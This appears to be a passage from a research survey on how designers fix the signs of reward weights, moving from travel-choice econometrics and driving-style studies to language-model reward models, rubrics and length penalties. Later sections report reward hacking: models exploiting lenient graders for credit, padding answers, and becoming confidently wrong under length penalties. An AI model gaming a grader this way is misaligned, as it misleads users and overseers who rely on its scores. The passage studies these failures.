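The respondents also reported adding to their travel. About three quarters sometimes or often travelled just for fun, nearly two thirds took a longer route to see more of their surroundings, and more than half went to a more distant destination than necessary, partly because they enjoyed getting there. Only 6% never did any of the seven things that Mokhtarian and Salomon considered the purest signs of wanting to travel for its own sake.

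Mokhtarian, Salomon and Redmond (2001), in *Understanding the Demand for Travel*, conclude from the same project that travel has an intrinsic positive value. The survey better supports a weaker claim, that many people enjoy some of their travel. Someone can like driving and still prefer a 20-minute commute to a 40-minute one. Mokhtarian and Salomon expect that, despite the instructions, respondents confused the movement itself with what they do at the destination and what they do on the way, such as reading or thinking. The people who replied may also have liked travel more than most people do.

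Data on actual choices should be more informative, but they produce ambiguous signs too. Economists use choices between, say, a train and a flight to estimate how much weight people give to time and money. The ratio of the weight on time to the weight on cost is the value of travel-time savings, which planners use to decide whether a new railway is worth building. Many of these studies use a mixed logit model, in which the weights vary from person to person. Some estimate that a share of travellers have a positive weight on travel time, meaning they would pay for a longer trip.

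Hess, Bierlaire and Polak (2005), in *Estimation of value of travel-time savings using mixed logit models*, doubt that anyone places a negative value on saving travel time. In the standard economic theory they rely on, people divide their time between work, leisure and travel, and saving an hour of travel is worth the value of an extra hour of leisure minus the value of the hour spent travelling. If someone values leisure at $12 an hour and travelling at $5, saving an hour is worth $7 to them. If they value travelling at $15 an hour, the saving is worth nothing rather than −$3, because they could already have taken a longer route, and would have done so until another hour of travel was worth no more than an hour of leisure.

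This argument depends on the traveller being able to lengthen the trip. A train passenger who would like a longer ride can't do that if the train keeps to a fixed schedule. Neither can someone whose car is driven by a learned policy, so a designer can't rely on the theory to fix the sign of travel time in that case.

### How forcing a sign can distort the other weights

Hess and colleagues offer two other explanations for positive estimates. The first is that the data omit something people like that comes with longer trips, such as comfort or scenery. For example, a commuter may choose a longer walk because it goes through a park.

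Suppose, for example, that all features are scaled equally and a traveller's true weights are −1 for time, −1 for cost and +2 for scenery. The analyst has no data on scenery, which rises by 0.8 for each extra unit of time. The estimated weight on time is then −1 + 2 × 0.8 = +0.6, while the estimated weight on cost is still correct. Constraining the weight on time to be non-positive sets it to zero. If slower trips are also cheaper, with a correlation of −0.5 between time and cost, the estimated weight on cost then becomes −1 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = −1.3. The constraint brings the weight on time closer to the truth but makes the traveller seem 30% more sensitive to cost than they are. Measuring scenery would have corrected both weights.

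The second explanation is the assumed shape of the distribution of weights. Hess and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated choices, for which they knew the true weights. They used the trip details from 4,306 observations of travel between Toronto and Montreal by air, car or rail, and gave each simulated traveller a weight on time that was negative or, for 16.5% of them, exactly zero. They then fitted four models to the choices. The last three columns of the table are in Canadian dollars per hour.

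| Assumption about the weight on time | Average weight on time | Weight on cost | Average value of time | Standard deviation | Range of the middle 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | −0.041 | −0.035 | 70 | 56 | 0 to 192 |
| The same for everyone | −0.011 | −0.048 | 14 | none | none |
| Normal distribution | −0.040 | −0.022 | 109 | 94 | −76 to 293 |
| Lognormal distribution, always negative | −0.063 | −0.031 | 120 | 200 | 7 to 590 |
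| S_B distribution, with limits estimated from the data | −0.042 | −0.025 | 101 | 69 | 1 to 187 |

The normal distribution implied that 12.4% of travellers had a positive weight on time, though none did. A normal curve is symmetrical, so one centred near zero and wide enough to cover the most impatient travellers must also extend into positive values. The model with the normal distribution still fitted the choices best, so a good fit is no evidence that the positive weights are real.

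The lognormal distribution forces the sign, but its long tail made some travellers seem willing to pay enormous sums to save an hour. The model also estimated the simulated travellers' constant preference for rail, which is unrelated to time, at 0.69 when the true value was 0.4. The other two models with varying weights came closer. However, the lognormal model's estimated weight on cost was the closest of the four to the true value.

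Hess and colleagues recommend distributions such as the S_B, whose limits the analyst estimates from the data. In their test, the estimated upper limit was not significantly different from zero, so the choices supported the assumed sign. They treat a clearly positive limit, which fixing the limit at zero would hide, as a warning that something is missing from the model. In that case they advise looking for the missing feature and, if that fails, giving the weight a different name and not using it to value time.

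The same advice makes sense for a learner that infers rewards from demonstrations. A designer can first estimate the weights without sign constraints and investigate any with an unexpected sign. This doesn't settle which explanation is correct, since a person who enjoys travelling itself and a person who enjoys the view can make identical choices.

### Signs that differ between people

If people really disagree about a feature, one sign for everyone is wrong for some of them, and collecting more data from the group doesn't fix that. Suppose each unit of brisk cornering raises the reward by 1 for 70 out of 100 passengers and lowers it by 1 for the other 30. The average weight is +0.4. A learner that uses this average and adds two units of cornering raises the average reward by 0.8 but lowers it by 2 for each of the other 30.

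Cornering is probably a feature whose sign varies between people, since a third of Mokhtarian and Salomon's respondents said that they liked moving at high speeds. In product surveys, the standard examples are brand, colour and style. For these attributes, Sawtooth Software asks each person for their order of preference elsewhere in the survey and applies it only to that person's part-worths. For price and speed, it still applies the same order to everyone. A person's order may be partial, for example ranking style C above style B without ranking either against style A. Each order covers only the levels within one attribute, not how much that attribute matters.

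Before seeing any demonstrations, a learner could get a person's signs in the same way, by asking one question about each feature whose sign is in doubt. This takes little work compared with estimating the weights, but it assumes that people can answer the question correctly.

The analyst has to rule out noise before treating disagreement about a weight's sign as real. Hess and colleagues suggest estimating each person's weight given that person's own choices, instead of relying on the overall distribution. A model may imply that a sizeable share of people have positive weights even when very few individuals can be identified as having one.

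### Signs that differ between situations

The same person may want different things as a driver and as a passenger. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, studied this with 15 students in a driving simulator. Each participant first drove a 9.6-mile track. In a later session, they rode in a simulated autonomous car through four situations from the track, such as a lane change forced by a slow car ahead. They experienced each situation in four driving styles: an aggressive one, a defensive one, another participant's and their own. They weren't told that one style was their own, and the researchers had changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings to keep them from recognising it.

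Basu and colleagues compared the driving styles using a defensiveness score computed from features such as the distance to the car in front and the speed in turns. On average, participants preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012). Nine of the 15 participants preferred a different style from their own in at least one situation. The statistical test appears to treat each rating as a separate observation even when several came from the same person, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-value suggests.

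Most participants thought they were choosing their own style. In each situation, 80% to 93% preferred the style they believed was closest to theirs, but 46% to 67% misidentified their own style. The correlation between the defensiveness of the style they preferred and the style they believed was theirs was 0.86. The correlation between the defensiveness of the style they believed was theirs and their actual style was only 0.40.

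This is a problem for learners that copy the demonstrator, because these participants couldn't demonstrate what they wanted. Sign constraints help only partly. Keeping a greater distance improves the safety feature, but if it also slows the trip, the car no longer does at least as well as the demonstrator on every feature. When v* is zero, a maximin policy rules out this trade, although the passenger would welcome it. The signs of speed and safety can both be right here, but the rate at which a person would trade one for the other changes between the driver's seat and the passenger's.

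The preferred direction also changed significantly with the traffic situation (p = 0.010). Participants preferred a clearly more defensive style than their own in a lane change with a fast car approaching from behind and in a left turn at a traffic light. In the first lane-change situation, they instead preferred a somewhat more aggressive style than their own on average, though that difference was not significant by itself.

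Forsey-Smerek and colleagues would describe many such changes as changes in how much a feature matters, which is what their calibrated features capture. If φ′(s) is the calibrated value of a feature in situation s, the model assumes that a person who is asked which of two situations respects the feature better picks the first with probability

P(first) = e^φ′(s₁) / (e^φ′(s₁) + e^φ′(s₂))

Training adjusts φ′ to make the person's answers as likely as possible. An answer of "equal" counts as half a vote for each situation. The formula fits that answer best when the two calibrated values are the same. After enough such answers about a cold stove, φ′ is nearly flat, and the distance to the stove hardly affects the reward.

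Forsey-Smerek and colleagues simulated a robot carrying a block of varying weight, a cup that might be full or a utensil that might be sharp. They report that their method needed a tenth as many questions about overall preferences as the alternatives to reach the same accuracy. But they wrote the simulated people's seven context rules themselves, so this shows that the method can learn such rules but doesn't show that real preferences follow them. In their small user study, the rules also differed from person to person, so preferences can vary with both the situation and the person.

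### Preferences that reverse past an ideal level

One participant in Basu and colleagues' study complained that the car "gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably", though it was replaying that participant's own driving. Two others made similar comments about their own lane changes. Distance to other cars is desirable up to a point, and these participants seem to have left more than they wanted as passengers.

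Travel time may work in the same way. Mokhtarian and Salomon found suggestive evidence that people have a desired amount of travel, and want more when they are below it and less when they are above it. This would explain why someone with a very short commute might want a longer one while most commuters want a shorter one, even if their underlying preferences are the same.

The standard remedy in marketing research is to use a more flexible formula for the attribute. Cattin and Punj list four common shapes for how an attribute's value changes with its level. A linear function can represent three of them, while a quadratic function or a separate part-worth for each level can represent all four. A straight line cannot represent a peak in the middle, for example.

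A preference for an ideal level can easily look like a disagreement between people or a preference that depends on the situation. Suppose everyone's ideal gap to the car in front is two seconds. Drivers who keep one second will want more and drivers who keep three will want less, so they seem to disagree. If the same drivers keep one second in dense traffic and three on an open road, their preference seems to depend on the situation. This could account for some of the differences Basu and colleagues found. In the lane-change situation where participants preferred a more aggressive style than their own, several had driven more defensively than the defensive car, so they may have been above their ideal.

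Researchers would have to vary one feature over at least three levels, for the same person in the same situation, to tell the cases apart. A preference for a middle level indicates an ideal. If the preferred direction at a given level reverses when only the situation changes, the sign depends on the situation. If it reverses when only the person changes, people disagree. Basu and colleagues varied the people, the situations and the styles, but each style changed several features at once, and participants could choose among only four styles.

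## Fixed signs in reward models for language models

The developers of a chatbot also have to decide which features of its behaviour are good. They usually train it in two steps. First, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers people prefer. Then reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot's language model so that its answers score higher.

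Most reward models output a single number, so it is hard to tell what that number depends on. If it rises with length, a chatbot trained on it becomes wordy even though nobody decided that length is good. Some designs therefore score each answer on named attributes, such as correctness and verbosity, and combine the scores with a formula. Each attribute is a reward feature, and the designer again chooses the sign of its weight. Unlike a car's speed, which a simulator can report exactly, the attribute scores usually come from another learned model, the grader, which makes mistakes.

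### Attribute scores with the same weights for every prompt

The simplest formula is a weighted sum, with the grader's scores as the features. A designer who finds the answers too long can give verbosity a negative weight. NVIDIA collected ratings for models of this kind. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) collected separate ratings for several attributes, because a model trained on overall preferences can learn to favour answers only for being long. Its follow-up, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), has about 10,700 prompts with two answers each. At least three people rated every answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

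They then trained language models with the score

0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

Verbosity has a weight of zero here rather than a negative one, so a padded answer and a concise one get the same score if their other ratings match. The weights are those that best separated good answers from bad ones on RewardBench, a standard test made of answer pairs. When Wang, Dong and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on this score, the average length of its answers barely changed, from 1,514 characters to 1,497. Training lasted only 64 steps, so a longer run might still have changed the length.

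In another method, they trained the model to produce answers with requested ratings. They requested the top rating for helpfulness, correctness and coherence but a 2 for verbosity, which worked better than a 4. They had requested a 4 with the original HelpSteer data, whose answers were a third as long. In effect, they treated verbosity as a feature with an ideal level, and the rating for that level depended on the data. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) uses the five attributes to define different targets instead of one correct setting, and tests how well a model can adapt to each.

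### Non-negative weights that vary with the prompt

One set of weights is unlikely to suit every prompt, since safety matters much more in a question about poisons than in one about algebra. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, a reward model that scores 19 attributes and uses a small neural network to compute their weights from the prompt. The weights g_i(x) for a prompt x are non-negative and sum to 1. Syed and Schapire's adversary can choose any weights that meet the same constraints, but ArmoRM learns its weights from data on people's preferences.

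Most of the 19 scores rose with verbosity, so any non-negative weights would have favoured long answers. Wang, Xiong and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score r_v from each attribute score r_i:

r_i′ = r_i − λ_i r_v

They chose λ_i so that r_i′ had no correlation with verbosity in a reference set of rated answers. The final score is the sum of g_i(x) r_i′. Collecting the verbosity terms shows the weight that verbosity ends up with:

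weight on verbosity = −Σ g_i(x) λ_i, summed over the other attributes

Suppose λ is 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. For an algebra question with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the weight on verbosity is −0.48. For a question about poisons with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, it is −0.34. The size of ArmoRM's weight on verbosity changes with the prompt, but its sign stays negative as long as the λ_i are positive.

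ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, while an ordinary reward model with the same underlying language model scored 83.6. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the verbosity correction, because the attributes and the prompt-dependent weights changed too. Prompt-dependent weights also make the model harder to inspect. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes software for analysing reward models, warns that representing ArmoRM's reward as a single direction would be misleading, because the effective direction differs between prompts.

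### Rubrics with positive and negative points

A rubric is a list of written criteria for one prompt, each with a number of points. A grader, usually a language model, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) contains 5,000 medical conversations with physician-written rubrics. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes an answer's score as the sum of the points for all the criteria it meets, including those with negative points, divided by the rubric's total positive points.

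For training, they give a formula that also rewards an answer for avoiding bad things:

R = (positive points earned + negative points avoided) / (all points, ignoring their signs)

For example, a rubric might give 7 points for advising the patient to call an ambulance, 3 for naming possible causes and −5 for recommending a wrong dose. Answer A does all three, and answer B only advises calling an ambulance. HealthBench's formula gives A 5/10 and B 7/10, and the training formula gives them 10/15 and 12/15. The two formulas always rank answers to the same prompt in the same order, because the training score equals (P × HealthBench score + N)/(P + N), where P is the total of the positive points and N the total of the negative ones. An empty answer gets 5/15 for avoiding the wrong dose, but this is harmless because the training formula in effect adds the same 5/15 to every answer's score. If the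 rubric had no criterion for the wrong dose, A would score 10/10 and beat B.

Some recent designs have no negative points. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), every weight is non-negative, so the rubric has to phrase faults as things to avoid. *V-Rubrics* (2026) also turns each pitfall into a criterion that a good answer meets, and adds a veto under which a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for the positive criteria. A would get nothing in the example. This rule is noncompensatory, since no amount of good content can make up for a pitfall.

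The positive form also prevents a grading mistake. When a criterion describes a flaw and carries negative points, the grader has to report it as "met" if the answer has the flaw. The grading instructions that Mahmoud and colleagues print include two worked examples to explain this, one for the criterion "Is overly verbose". A grader that mistakenly reports whether the answer is good reverses the criterion's sign, even though the criterion's author chose it correctly.

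Each rubric applies to one prompt, so its signs only have to be right for that prompt. This is like splitting a feature by context until each prompt is its own context. Someone then has to choose signs for thousands of prompts, and often a language model does it. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) instructs the model writing the rubric to include a criterion about conciseness only "if brevity is valued", so that model chooses the sign on length.

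### When people and graders prefer longer answers

People usually have a small preference for longer answers. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds that the answers people chose were slightly longer on average than the ones they rejected, and that length alone was not enough to tell the two apart.

The two HelpSteer datasets suggest that the preference for verbosity depends on how long the answers already are. Answers in the first dataset averaged about 500 characters, and verbosity had a correlation of 0.26 with helpfulness. Answers in the second averaged about 1,500 characters, and the correlation was 0.06. Wang, Dong and colleagues conclude that verbosity influenced the later raters less. Raters with an ideal length in mind would produce the same pattern, since extra detail helps a terse answer more than a full one. The prompts, the answering models and the rating procedure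 also changed between the datasets, so the comparison can't establish why the correlation fell. Raters could also care about length despite a correlation of 0.06, if some prompts call for long answers and others for short ones.

Reward models vary more than people do in how they score length. *PIKA* (2025) reports scores for 5,000 prompts with five answers each. The preferred answer was on average only 7.5% longer than the rejected one, and it was the longest of the five for 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% by chance. The correlation between length and score was 0.31.

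*One Bias After Another* (2026) tests whether a reward model picks a correct answer over an incorrect one equally often when the correct answer is long and when it is short. Every model tested had a length bias. An older model preferred long answers. Newer models, whose developers had selected the training data to remove that preference, sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a correct one. The data selection had apparently changed the weight on length from positive to negative.

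### One sign on length for every prompt

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested the simplest fixed sign. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on a reward model's score minus a penalty for length:

R = (reward model's score) − λ × (number of tokens)/100

A token is a word or part of a word. The experiments used penalty strengths of λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each. The table compares λ = 0 (no penalty) with λ = 8.

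| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that it was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, but the model's answers became shorter, more confident and more often wrong. Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues explain that penalising length discourages hedging, and reward models treat an answer without hedging as confident. The penalty could also have increased flattery, because in 14,375 answers from eight models to people who described a conflict in which they were at fault, those that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter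 than the others. However, measured flattery did not change significantly in the training runs.

They also tested corrections similar to ArmoRM's on existing reward models. One published method removes the relationship between length and reward across a set of answers. On AlpacaEval, which contains general requests, it reduced the average size of the correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, though, the four strongest reward models now preferred shorter ones. On school mathematics problems, all five models preferred longer answers after the correction, four of them more strongly than before. A correction that makes the average correlation zero can therefore leave opposite preferences on different kinds of prompt. ArmoRM's correction has the same weakness in principle, because it also uses an average over a reference set.

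Rubrics can give length a positive sign without mentioning it. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics whose criteria all had positive weights. About 90% of the weight was on things an answer should contain, such as a fact or a warning, and 9% was on things it should avoid. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The table gives ratings from 1 to 7 by three strong language models that did not see the rubrics.

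| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

When the same three models judged with the rubrics, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the prompts. Without the rubrics, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. All the criteria may well have had the right sign, since each fact is worth including if nothing else changes. But a longer answer also contains more false claims, and the rubrics could deduct few points for those.

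On HealthBench's prompts, the same training lowered the overall rating by only 0.24. Mahmoud and colleagues say the weaker effects there are consistent with HealthBench's rubrics, which put more weight on things to avoid. The rubrics can't explain this difference, because the trained model was the same and the judges used no rubric for these ratings. The prompts are a more likely cause, and answers to them grew by a factor of only 1.7, instead of 2.8.

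A designer can also fix the sign on length only in the cases where they are sure of it. In *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025), the reward favours shorter answers only on easy problems, and only when comparing correct answers with each other. Training on it shortened the answers considerably with little loss of accuracy. This is partly due to selection, because the reported version is the one with the shortest answers among those that lost at most one point of accuracy on a validation set. Still, the two conditions avoid rewarding the most obvious kind of short answer, one that leaves out the work and gets the problem wrong.

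### Is the sign wrong, or the score?

A model trained on attribute scores may get worse because the designer chose a wrong sign or because the grader scored the attribute wrongly. Mahmoud and colleagues come closest to separating these causes. They keep the prompts, answers and rubrics fixed and compare the grader used in training with a panel of three stronger models, so any difference is due to the grading.

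With a weak grader, much of the apparent progress came from grading errors. Every 25 training steps, a panel checked the criteria for which the model had newly earned credit. By the end, the whole panel rejected 65% of this new credit on the medical prompts and 75% on the science prompts, up from 39% and 63% at the start. Typically the grader had given credit for meeting half of a two-part criterion, or for a claim that the answer only implied. With a strong grader, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 28%. Overall quality fell by 2.26 points on medical prompts and 1.65 on science prompts with the weak grader, and by 0.95 and 0.31 with the strong one. The remaining loss suggests that the rubrics were also flawed.

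This test finds missing penalties, not reversed signs, because the training rubrics had no negative weights and nobody deliberately reversed a sign. The results also depend on the panel of three judges, whose gradings agreed with those of human experts only about as well as experts agree with each other. All three judges may share the same errors. Even the ratings made without a rubric assume some signs, because the judges' instructions define conciseness as a quality to reward and say that a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, accurate answer. The low conciseness ratings therefore show that the answers became bloated by this standard, but they don't measure how many patients would have minded.

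The length penalty in *Reward Bias Substitution* avoids one of these problems because tokens can be counted exactly, so its failure can't come from measuring length badly. But the rest of the reward came from a learned model, which may have overvalued confident answers. The experiment also doesn't show whether a negative sign was wrong for the trivia questions or the penalty was just too large, and it judged answers by accuracy rather than by which ones people preferred.

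Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed set of answers can't show, in general, whether a correction will work. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction, true reward and test answers, which differ only in the initial language model. Every test on those answers gives identical results in all four cases. After training, however, the correction succeeds in the first case, succeeds but introduces another bias in the second, shifts the problem to another feature in the third, and removes something useful in the fourth. A designer therefore has to train against the corrected reward, or at least use it to select among newly generated answers, and then measure the other features too. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published correction methods and found none with enough reported results to show that it had removed a bias rather than moved it to another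 feature.

None of these studies reverses the sign of one attribute while keeping the grader fixed and compares the result with people's preferences. HelpSteer2 has much of the data a first test would need, because the same people rated each answer's verbosity and helpfulness. One could estimate the weight on verbosity separately for each kind of prompt, first from the human ratings and then from a grader's scores. If the human ratings gave opposite signs for, say, summaries and tutorials, no single sign would be right. If only the grader's scores gave the wrong sign, the problem would be in the measurement. The human ratings are also inexact, since the raters agreed much less about verbosity (0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) than about helpfulness (0.79). The dataset also leaves out non-English prompts and most prompts that contain code, for which people may want answers of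 quite different lengths.
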